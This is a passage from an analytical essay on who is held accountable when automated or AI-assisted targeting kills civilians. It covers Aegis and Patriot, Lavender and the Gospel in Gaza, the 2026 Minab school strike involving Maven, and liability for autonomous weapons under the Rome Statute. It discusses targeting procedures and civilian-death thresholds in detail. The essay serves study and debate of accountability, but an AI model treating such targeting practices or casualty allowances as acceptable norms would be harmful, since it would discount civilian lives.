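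The Patriot crews' error looks like automation bias, but they were doing what their instructors had taught them. On the Vincennes, the error was to trust the computer too little. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computer's data. Telling crews to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have helped in one of these wars and hurt in the other. The crews needed a way to check their information and enough time to do it.

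### Did the operators take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes how an operator with little control over a system can protect the system's reputation by taking the blame. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner.

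After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy feared for the reputation of Aegis, but Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed overwrought sailors instead. Fogarty called the system's performance excellent and said it had "functioned as designed". It had, but the design included an instrument that kept querying the airfield after the aircraft had left, and large screens that could not show altitude.

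Still, the crew had more control than Elish's term "moral crumple zone" implies. Their consoles showed the correct altitude, and a person had to turn the firing key. The explanation for the disaster centred on the crew, which may have protected Aegis, but they suffered few consequences. The one censure was dropped, the captain received a medal, and the operators kept their careers.

The tactical director in the F/A-18 case fits better. An Army board recommended that a general reprimand him for not stopping the missile after launch, though it is unclear whether the Army ever issued the reprimand. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and accused the board of hindsight, since the crews had done as they were trained. But the director had a chance to abort the missile, and it was arguably part of his job to know which mode his batteries were in. The stronger objection is that the board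 singled him out when other people had devised the standby arrangement and chosen the automatic mode.

The Tornado case counts against Elish's thesis. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British board criticised the classification criteria, the rules, the training and the aircraft's own transponder. The junior minister Ivor Caplin presented the board's findings to Parliament and said that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004). He had to explain the deaths to Parliament, which could question him, but neither Parliament nor the board could discipline the Americans who had fired or the people who had written the criteria.

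Across the three cases, commanders and designers escaped accountability more completely than operators did. The published findings criticise designs and doctrine without identifying who was responsible for them. Raytheon, which built Patriot, briefed the Defense Science Board on the system's performance, but the board was only advisory and could not penalise the company. Yet Hawley's account suggests that some of the people who chose how to use Patriot had been warned a decade earlier, which is a better reason to hold them accountable than anything the crews knew in the minute or so they had to decide.

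### Fixing the machine

After the Vincennes incident, Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to show altitude on the large screens and make transponder queries follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, and researchers to study stress in combat. Crowe asked for displays that separated crucial information from other data. Carlucci approved these proposals, and the Navy later funded a long research programme on decisions under stress. Crist rejected Fogarty's proposed wording for radio warnings, which would have included an aircraft's transponder code so that its pilot could tell the warning was meant for him. Crist considered a version already in use adequate.

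The British began to carry out their board's recommendations and two from a senior commander: a transponder check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board called for new software, displays and training that would give operators more control, and for safe corridors for returning aircraft. In 2005 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, wrote that evaluating a Patriot battalion required simulated targets in realistic numbers, including friendly aircraft.

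Changes like these help later crews, but they do not make the system itself accountable, since neither Aegis nor Patriot can justify what it did or lose anything by being modified. The changes could be part of holding an organisation accountable if someone had to report on whether they had been made and whether they worked, to a body with power over that person. Reporting on whether they worked matters because the standby arrangement, a quick response to one fatal error, helped to cause another within two weeks.

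The transponders show what can happen when nobody has to give such a report. The Defense Science Board found that the military's encrypted identification system performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many earlier training exercises. The panel was "puzzled" that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Patriot crews in 2003 were therefore working with a defect the military had known about for years, and the panel's summary names no one responsible for fixing it.

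## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and at Minab

Aegis and Patriot tracked objects already in the air. Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used software at an earlier stage, to help draw up lists of people and buildings to bomb. Lavender, the Gospel and Maven are all decision-support systems, so a person is supposed to approve each target. Few of these targets were about to attack anyone, so reviewers had time that Rogers and the Patriot crews did not. Most public information about how reviewers used that time comes from anonymous sources.

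### Lavender and the Gospel

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) mainly recommends buildings as targets. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that the system extracts intelligence automatically and recommends targets to an analyst, with the goal of a complete match between its recommendation and the analyst's own identification. Closer agreement could result from a better system, but also from an analyst who accepted every recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told an interviewer that in the 2021 war the military's new targeting machine had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza, where analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

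Lavender recommends people as targets. The main account of it, Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), was published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call and draws on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said engineers trained the system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then looked for similar features in everyone else, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often, and gave almost every person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Officers chose the score above which a person became a target, and at times they lowered it to get more names. Early in the war the list reached about 37,000 people. One officer objected that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not regard as fighters.

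About two weeks into the war, according to the same officers, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. Commanders then allowed its wholesale use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure the target was a man, and called himself "a stamp of approval". Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a listed man had gone home, and the air force often bombed him there. The officers said the rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

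If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, the list contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Nobody outside the military knows how many of them it attacked. Checking the target's sex would have caught hardly any of these errors, since most of the people wrongly listed would also have been men. The 10 percent error rate also excludes the families, because the officers counted an error only when the listed man himself was not a militant.

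The military denied most of this. It said it had no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. Analysts had to examine each target independently, it said, and commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military was describing what its procedures require and the officers were describing what they did under pressure. A *New York Times* investigation in December 2024 supports the officers on one point. It found that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike, and the military acknowledged that its rules had changed. The figures of 20 seconds and 90 percent still rest on Abraham's sources. Six officers are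 a small group, but they were describing their own work, and several admitted things that reflect badly on them.

### Who lost a post over Gaza

On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones fired at three cars belonging to World Central Kitchen, an American charity that had just delivered food to a warehouse in central Gaza. The strikes killed seven aid workers. The charity had agreed its route with the military, but the officers directing the drones believed that a gunman was in one of the cars. Four days later the military published the findings of a team under a retired general, Yoav Har-Even, which blamed mistaken identification, errors of judgement and breaches of procedure. Herzi Halevi, the chief of the general staff, dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three more senior officers, including the general in charge of the southern front.

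The published findings do not suggest that software chose the convoy. People misread what they saw, as they had at Kunduz. The military decided within days whom to dismiss.

Most inquiries into the conduct of Israeli forces in Gaza have led to no reported finding of wrongdoing. Action on Armed Violence, a British research charity, examined 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that the military had said it was investigating or would investigate. One led to a prison sentence for abusing detainees, and five others to some finding of wrongdoing. The military closed seven without finding fault, and 39 were still open or had no reported outcome. The charity relied on English-language news reports, so it could have missed some outcomes. Military lawyers can also take years over a serious case.

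Outside pressure probably explains much of the speed of the dismissals after the convoy strike. Six of the seven dead were foreigners, including British, Australian, Polish, American and Canadian citizens, and President Biden spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu about the strike the day before the dismissals. Something similar happened after Israeli soldiers killed 15 Palestinian medics and rescue workers near Rafah in March 2025. The military changed its account after a video from a dead medic's phone contradicted it, and then dismissed a deputy battalion commander, partly for giving an incomplete and inaccurate report.

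Another explanation, specific to the Lavender strikes, is that the officers may have been following procedure, unlike those who attacked the convoy and whose breach Har-Even's team could identify. If Abraham's sources are right, procedure allowed an officer to approve a name from Lavender in 20 seconds and bomb a house with 15 civilians inside. An inquiry limited to whether he broke the rules would clear him even if the man on the list was a civilian. Holding anyone to account for that death would require questioning whoever accepted a 10 percent error rate and set the civilian limit. No published Israeli inquiry is known to have questioned them. The victims' relatives usually can't start such an inquiry, since the military doesn't tell them whether software proposed the target.

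### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab while classes were in session. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, on land that had once been part of the base. According to Amnesty International's *Those responsible for deadly and unlawful US strike on school*, guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures inside the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

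Satellite imagery showed the building's change of use. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty's finding that a wall between the school and the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times (September 2026), describes a 2018 satellite image that shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

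President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In March The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two American officials who said the military's preliminary findings pointed to the United States. A CNN report by Cohen (2026), *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says the military had reached that view within a week of the strike. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. On 14 July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would "ever be able to say what happened there".

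Published death tolls differ, partly because they come from different dates.

| Who gives the figure | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Just Security, March | At least 165 | Not given separately |
| Amnesty International, March | 168 | Over 100 |
| Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| The Intercept, March | At least 175 | Most |
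| Cohen, citing Iranian state media, July | 182 | 168 |
| Los Angeles Times (Bloomberg), September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Iranian state media seem to have given 168 both as the number of children killed and as the total death toll. In Cohen's report, it is the number of children. Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet relays Iran's Press TV, gives 168 as the total, with 123 children aged 7 to 12. The figure of 123 children matches Bloomberg's. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that only the Iranian authorities had confirmed any count. Since then the research group Airwars has recorded the names and ages of the dead from open sources, as its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes. The US government has not confirmed any figure.

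### How the old label reached the missile

The satellite images are public, but the explanation of why American planners missed what the images show comes almost entirely from officials who described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry to Bloomberg. These officials took part in the inquiry, so they should know what it found, but readers cannot check whether their account is complete or who benefits from it.

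By their account, the mistake began in the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. Years earlier, someone had correctly classified the site as an IRGC facility, but nobody updated the entry after the school separated from the base. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both this type of database, known as MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS.

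One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main database. The Decoder's headline describes this as a note saying that the site was a school, but the Los Angeles Times article says only that the analyst remarked on modifications. The wording matters for judging anyone who might have read the note later, because a statement that the site was now a school should have ruled it out as a target, while a remark about a new wall, for example, would have called for another look.

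In February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the campaign, gave the IRGC's navy high priority. Its staff entered the Minab site and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg and other reporting, says planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

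People then reviewed the target. The usual chain includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. Confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout, according to the officials. Each reviewer could therefore take comfort from the others' agreement, although all of them were relying on the same old entry. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles then struck the building and its grounds. (Just Security counts three missiles on the compound as a whole.)

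Three of CNN's sources said that officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and had ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts. Officials cited by Bloomberg, however, said that staff had expected the software to flag stale information and got no warning. Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if they were so general that staff stopped noticing them. If the alerts were clear, the planners who dismissed them have the most to explain, but if staff had no warning, suspicion shifts to those who maintained the database and chose the tools.

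### What Maven did and did not do

Maven, a product of the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data into a single picture for commanders. Senior American officials said the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and check them against an operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

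None of these sources says that Maven decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people still made the final decisions about what to strike and when. Just Security notes that in March officials also thought an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have caused the error. That judgement is compatible with the later finding that staff relied too much on Maven, because the software could have processed a false entry as designed while its users assumed it had also checked the entry.

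Such an assumption would be an unusual form of automation bias. The Patriot crews trusted a classification that their computer had made, whereas some staff at Central Command seem to have trusted Maven to perform a check that, by Palantir's account, was never one of its functions. The officials could not explain where the staff got this idea.

Older figures on Maven's accuracy have little bearing on the error at Minab because they measure how well it recognises objects in images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in poor conditions. According to the officials, the error at Minab came from a label that a person had entered and nobody had updated. Even a perfect image recogniser would have made no difference unless someone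 had set it to compare new images with old labels.

Palantir has since built something close to such a check. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that new functions in Maven re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it, and have already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts have also proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. The new functions are some evidence that a check was technically possible before the war, but not that Palantir had promised one.

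### The missing civilian-harm review

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the civilian-harm units the Pentagon built up after the Kabul strike. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut the staff of several teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

No member of that team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews weren't mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years. They were meant to map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who would be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack.

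Bloomberg's reporters thought it was unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake. A reviewer using the same database would have started with the same false label. But someone whose job was to find civilians near an IRGC base would have had a reason to check a recent image, and the school was less than 100 yards away. Even a reviewer who accepted the label might then have asked about the painted playground. The team had only one person for more than 1,000 targets, however, so it could not have reviewed each one thoroughly.

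Hegseth answers to the president and Congress for the staffing decision. He can also defend the cuts as ordinary management, and nobody can prove that any particular cut caused a child's death. If the cuts did contribute, they did so indirectly, and people that far removed from a strike have rarely been held individually accountable. The casualty files from Iraq and Syria recorded no disciplinary action even against people who worked much closer to the bombing.

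### The inquiry that Central Command kept

In March Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would conduct a "command investigation", which he said would take "as long as necessary". Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes him as promising, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it."

The general submitted a first version of the report in April, according to members of Congress cited in a CNN article that Egypt Independent republished. Central Command has kept it since. One of CNN's sources said the command had "locked down" the investigation, so only a handful of officers could see what the interviews had revealed, while American commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. If so, the command withheld the lessons when they were most useful. The Kunduz report, by contrast, came out within about seven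 months.

As of early July, the military had also not asked DIA analysts to examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, as they normally do after a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent inquiry was meant to replace this review, because the incident needed investigators who had no part in the strike. Cohen's source disagreed, saying both could have gone ahead at once. The official's argument has some force against the DIA, which oversees the database that contained the error, but it also applies to Central Command, which planned the strike and now controls the report about it.

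The same official said the report was late because the failures, which went back years and involved many layers, needed further examination. But officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, another Bloomberg report, published in The Straits Times, said that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the findings at least until after the congressional elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. By late November 2026, more than two weeks after the elections, no report or disciplinary action had become public.

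In March, Human Rights Watch called for a hearing on how the military distinguishes civilians from combatants, including AI's role (*US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability*, 2026). In May, Cooper told members of Congress that he was committed to transparency. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). On 8 October, more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth about an "apparent lack of action and accountability", and a week later Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the delay "disgraceful".

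Both chambers' drafts of the annual defence bill include language about the report. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days from completion to submit it to the Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon could delay submission because it decides when an investigation is complete, so a fixed date would be much harder to evade. Submitting the report to the committee would also not make it public.

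### Was it a crime?

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent investigators, reported on 17 September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a second American strike that day, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The findings are not binding on any court, and reasonable grounds is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

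The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". That would answer an accusation of deliberately killing schoolchildren, but the mission had accused the United States of recklessness about whether the building was military.

Independent lawyers have also criticised the mission. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) summarises its finding on Minab as a reckless failure to verify the target, and argues that the mission should have said more to make a convincing case. Amnesty's analysis in March shows the gap by setting out two possibilities. Amnesty wrote that if the attackers failed to recognise the school, this was gross negligence and a serious violation of the law, but if they knew about it and attacked without feasible precautions, they acted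 recklessly and prosecutors should investigate a war crime. Most of what officials have since told reporters fits the first possibility. The ignored warnings that CNN reported are the best evidence for the second, and only the unpublished interviews are likely to show who saw those warnings.

*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), dated 17 November, uses the available evidence to examine whether the strike violated the law of armed conflict. Their second article, *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, addresses American accountability for it. Separating these questions is useful because they can have different answers. A state breaches its duty to verify if its forces as a whole did too little, even when no single officer had the knowledge that a criminal conviction requires. Minab could easily be such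 a case, with the 2019 observation in one system and the authority to strike somewhere else.

Calling the strike a mistake does not settle either half. An article in Lawfare argues that mistakes in selecting the target would not excuse American forces if they had failed to take necessary measures, such as keeping their no-strike lists up to date. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* extends the duty to verify to the software, so that a military using AI in targeting must take precautions to ensure the system is accurate and reliable. Under that duty, a commander in the Minab case could not cite a recommendation from Maven as verification of the target unless someone had first established that Maven's recommendations were reliable enough for that purpose.

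The most likely way to hold individuals accountable is military prosecution, which commanders declined to pursue after Kunduz. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) quotes a legal analysis that recommends using Article 92 of the American military code, which covers dereliction of duty and requires only proof that an officer culpably neglected a duty. This charge seems unlikely to work against the people who kept the database, because a prosecutor would need to find someone whose specific duty was to correct that entry.

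According to Sputnik, an Iranian vice president said in November that his government had submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, and was considering going to the International Criminal Court. Iran's own conduct may also come up in court. The editor who introduced Boothby's *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) asked why Iran would put a school next to a military facility, and Amnesty told the Iranian authorities to move civilians away from military objectives where feasible. American planners had a duty to check what they were bombing regardless of either point.

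### Whose job was it to check?

Almost everyone involved can name somebody else whose task it was to notice the school.

| Who | What they controlled | What they or others have said about the task |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | The main database and its delayed replacement | A spokesperson did not directly address the flaws and pointed to the thorough work of assigned analysts |
| Planners at Central Command | Which sites went into Maven | Some expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials |
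| Reviewers and commanders | Approval of the target | Cooper says that people made the final decisions; officials say those people were confident in the classification |
| Palantir | The software | A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" |
| Hegseth and Trump | The pace of the attack and the size of the civilian-harm teams | Hegseth promised an investigation; Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible and later that nobody would ever know |

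Palantir's contracts probably support its position. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that military users' understanding of such tools often differs from the contract. Palantir was in a good position to notice this, because it employs several former senior officers, and some of its staff work inside Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running. An investigator could ask whether any of them knew what the planners expected of Maven, but so far Palantir has had to explain itself only to journalists.

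Bovens's problem of many hands fits Minab better than Elish's moral crumple zone, which fits poorly so far because no operator has publicly taken the blame. Even so, the individuals responsible for particular decisions can be found. Somebody at the DIA was in charge of the database, somebody decided that the analyst's system need not connect to it, and a commander approved the target list. Hegseth himself cut the teams. A general has interviewed service members involved in the strike, so Central Command can probably already name the people behind several of these decisions.

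It is hard to judge whether the prospect of such an inquiry affected the planners. They had been ordered to prepare a huge attack within days, and a commander would have noticed a missing target at once, whereas a school still listed under an old label might never have been discovered. Their department had also just dismissed most of the people whose job was to look for such errors. None of the officials has said that this influenced anyone. But if CNN's sources are right that staff skipped the re-verification for expediency, those staff worried more about being late than about having to explain a wrong target.

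## Who could be convicted if an autonomous weapon killed civilians

People approved the target at Minab, whatever they expected the software to check. When an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, nobody approves them individually, and lawyers disagree about whether a court could convict anyone of a wrongful killing. A hypothetical case helps explain the disagreement.

A commander wants to destroy enemy rocket launchers in a farming district. He authorises 40 autonomous munitions, and an operator launches them one at a time over three days. Each munition searches the district, selects a vehicle and attacks it. The commander has read in the test report that the munitions misidentify a target in 2 percent of engagements. The 23rd munition classifies a family's truck, loaded with irrigation pipes, as a launcher and kills the five people inside.

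If every misidentification leads to an attack on civilians and the engagements are independent, the expected number of wrongful attacks is 40 × 0.02, or 0.8, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 percent. Before the first launch, the commander could know that a wrongful attack was slightly more likely than not, but not which munition would carry it out or whom it would kill.

In practice, both the 2 percent error rate and the assumption that errors are independent are doubtful. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that nobody can judge a weapon's reliability from laboratory results without considering who will use it and where. If the testers never tried a truck full of pipes, the error rate in this district could be much higher. Errors could also share a cause. In the extreme case, a single fault would affect either all 40 munitions or none, so there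 would be a 2 percent chance of 40 wrongful attacks. The expected number of wrongful attacks would still be 0.8, but the first error would mean that the other 39 munitions would also err.

As of 2025, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system, according to Marta Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

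### What the commander knew

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally allows a conviction only if the accused acted with intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2014 the court's appeals judges, ruling on the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, read those words as requiring virtual certainty, a standard that a 55 percent chance would not come close to meeting.

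Many national legal systems accept a weaker form of intent called *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees that his act may well cause harm and goes ahead anyway. A 2016 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers an officer who switches on a system that protects vehicles by firing automatically at incoming rockets. The system malfunctions and hits civilians. The post concludes that the international court would probably not convict the officer even if he had foreseen the risk, because Article 30 seems to exclude *dolus eventualis*.

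Two of the war crimes in Article 8 could apply to the commander. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. In a 2008 decision that Bo cites, the court's judges required direct intent for this crime, which means that the attacker must be aiming at the civilians. The commander was aiming at launchers. A human gunner who honestly took the truck for a launcher would also escape conviction, because under Article 32 a mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the required mental element. Unlike the gunner, the commander had no belief about the truck at all. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the responsibility gap as a situation in which an algorithm carries out the act and no human being has the state of mind that the crime requires.

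The other crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. If each wrongful attack kills five people, the commander can expect four civilian deaths in exchange for about 39 launchers, which few military lawyers would call clearly excessive. A prosecutor would also have to explain how the family's deaths were incidental when the munition had targeted their truck. The charge would not be available in a civil war, because the statute lists it only for international conflicts.

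The requirement of near certainty has an odd effect, because some decisions cover many more engagements than others.

| Decision | Engagements | Expected wrongful attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator launches one munition | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| The commander authorises the operation | 40 | 0.8 | 55% |
| A headquarters plans a campaign | 230 | 4.6 | 99% |
| An official buys a stock that the army later uses up | 1,000 | 20 | Over 99.99% |

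The people furthest from an attack that kills a family can be the most certain that autonomous munitions will kill some civilians. But that certainty alone can't make them guilty, because a government that sends a large army of human soldiers to war can be just as certain that some of them will mistake civilians for fighters, and the law does not treat every such decision as a war crime.

### Recklessness

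The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a lower standard. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. His trial judges held that wilfully attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, though not merely negligently, and the appeals judges agreed in 2006. The International Criminal Court does not have to follow these rulings, but a national court could cite them as some authority for convicting a commander who consciously took an unjustified risk.

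The commander's alternatives matter much more than the 2 percent figure in judging whether his risk was unjustified. If artillery would have killed more civilians, choosing the munitions was reasonable. If he could have kept the munitions away from the roads that farmers used, or waited a day for a drone to find the launchers, taking the same 2 percent risk looks reckless. Galić's case is also very different from this one, since his forces attacked civilians for almost two years.

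A recklessness charge becomes much stronger if the commander hears about the family and lets the remaining 17 launches go ahead. The chance of another wrongful attack is about 29 percent if errors are independent, and higher if the pipes caused the mistake and other trucks in the district carry them. He could halt the launches while somebody investigates, and the law of armed conflict requires him to suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

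Bo expects prosecutors to rely increasingly on failures like this. She reasons that if people mostly supervise weapons, their crimes will mostly be failures to supervise them properly, and courts will ask which risks they could foresee and understand. The ICRC post warns against lowering the mental standard for conviction just because the machine can't be tried. It compares the officer with one whose generally reliable soldier unexpectedly shoots a civilian, and says few people would hold that officer guilty as a principal. The warning is sound, but the comparison overlooks that the soldier can still be tried and that his officer has not read a report on how often he will attack the wrong people.

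### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

Under command responsibility, a commander could be convicted without intending the crime or actually knowing about it. But Article 28 of the Rome Statute limits this to crimes by "forces under his or her effective command and control", and the commander's duty is to try to prevent or repress those crimes or report them for prosecution.

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that the doctrine of command responsibility assumes commanders control human subordinates, and that it fails when applied to autonomous weapons. But he later calls it a key mechanism for holding commanders liable when they deploy a weapon with serious and foreseeable defects.

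Mako's first position fits the present law better. Article 28 requires a crime by someone under the commander's control, and a munition cannot commit a crime because it has no intent. No one can submit a munition for prosecution either, because Article 25 gives the court jurisdiction only over natural persons. Judges could hardly interpret "forces" to include munitions, because Article 22 requires them to read the definitions of crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy. Mako's second position describes a rule that states could adopt.

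Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can still be liable for crimes committed by human subordinates. If the operator had knowingly launched munitions at a crowded market and the commander had done nothing about it, Article 28 of the Rome Statute would apply. In this case the operator committed no crime, so Article 28 does not make the commander liable for the operator's conduct.

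### The operator, the developer and the buyer

The operator is the least culpable, because he launched each munition as ordered, with a 2 percent chance of error, and could not recall it. Courts may disagree, and Bo asks whether they will wrongly hold operators responsible, as has happened to pilots of automated aircraft. An operator with an abort button would be in a weaker position, as the Patriot tactical director was in 2003.

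A prosecutor would have to show that the developer did something that counts as part of the crime. *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024) treats this as the key question for programmers of autonomous weapons. The developer may have finished work years before the war, and a court would have to decide whether the commander's later choices broke the causal link. Under Article 25, assisting a crime is an offence only if the helper acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it, so selling a munition with an honest test report doesn't qualify.

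Concealing the weapon's error rate would change the developer's position. Suppose the developer knew the true rate was 20 percent and hid it. The commander would have relied on a false report, and the developer would have the guilty knowledge. Article 25 also covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one. That would fit a programmer who deliberately made a weapon attack civilians. A developer who only wanted to win the contract would more realistically be charged with fraud or negligent homicide under national law.

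The procurement official accepted the 2 percent error rate on the army's behalf, but no treaty sets a maximum. Bo finds no agreement on whether even a rate of 50 or 70 percent would make a weapon inherently indiscriminate. She cites the lawyer Paola Gaeta's suggestion that an official could be criminally responsible for seriously violating the duty to review new weapons. An official who commissioned proper tests and read the results has not violated that duty.

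Dereliction of duty, an American charge that a legal analysis proposed for Minab, is a lesser charge. The prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, that he knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that he wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. A commander who never opened the test report, or who used the munitions outside the conditions it covered, might well be guilty. The commander in this case read the report and followed the procedure, so whether he neglected a duty depends on what duties the army had given him. If regulations required him to stop after a suspected error and wait for an inquiry, continuing with the last 17 launches would be an offence, and a prosecutor could prove it from the launch log.

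### The state and the courts

A state can be responsible even if no one had criminal intent. The attack is fairly easy to attribute to the state because an officer's decision to release weapons is an act of the state. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) holds that the state therefore always remains responsible for the effects. For future weapons that could rewrite their own rules, it proposes treating the weapon like an organ of the state. Mako thinks a system's unpredictability makes its actions hard to attribute to a state, but the deliberate release of the munitions seems to answer that objection.

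A breach is harder to show because the law of armed conflict, which prohibits attacks on civilians, judges commanders by what they could reasonably have known and done. If the commander took every feasible precaution, the state can argue that it broke no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake excuses a state. Even if it does not, the claim normally belongs to the victims' government, which may not want to pursue it.

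A lawsuit by the victims' relatives would probably fail. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the American government for its employees' negligence, excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or that arise abroad. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the United States and companies involved in making Aegis. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992, reasoning that the combat exclusion should protect the manufacturers too. In foreign courts the state could claim immunity, which the International Court of Justice upheld in 2012 for acts of German forces during the Second World War. Mako adds that the relatives might never obtain the evidence, because the weapon's design and training data could be classified.

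### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

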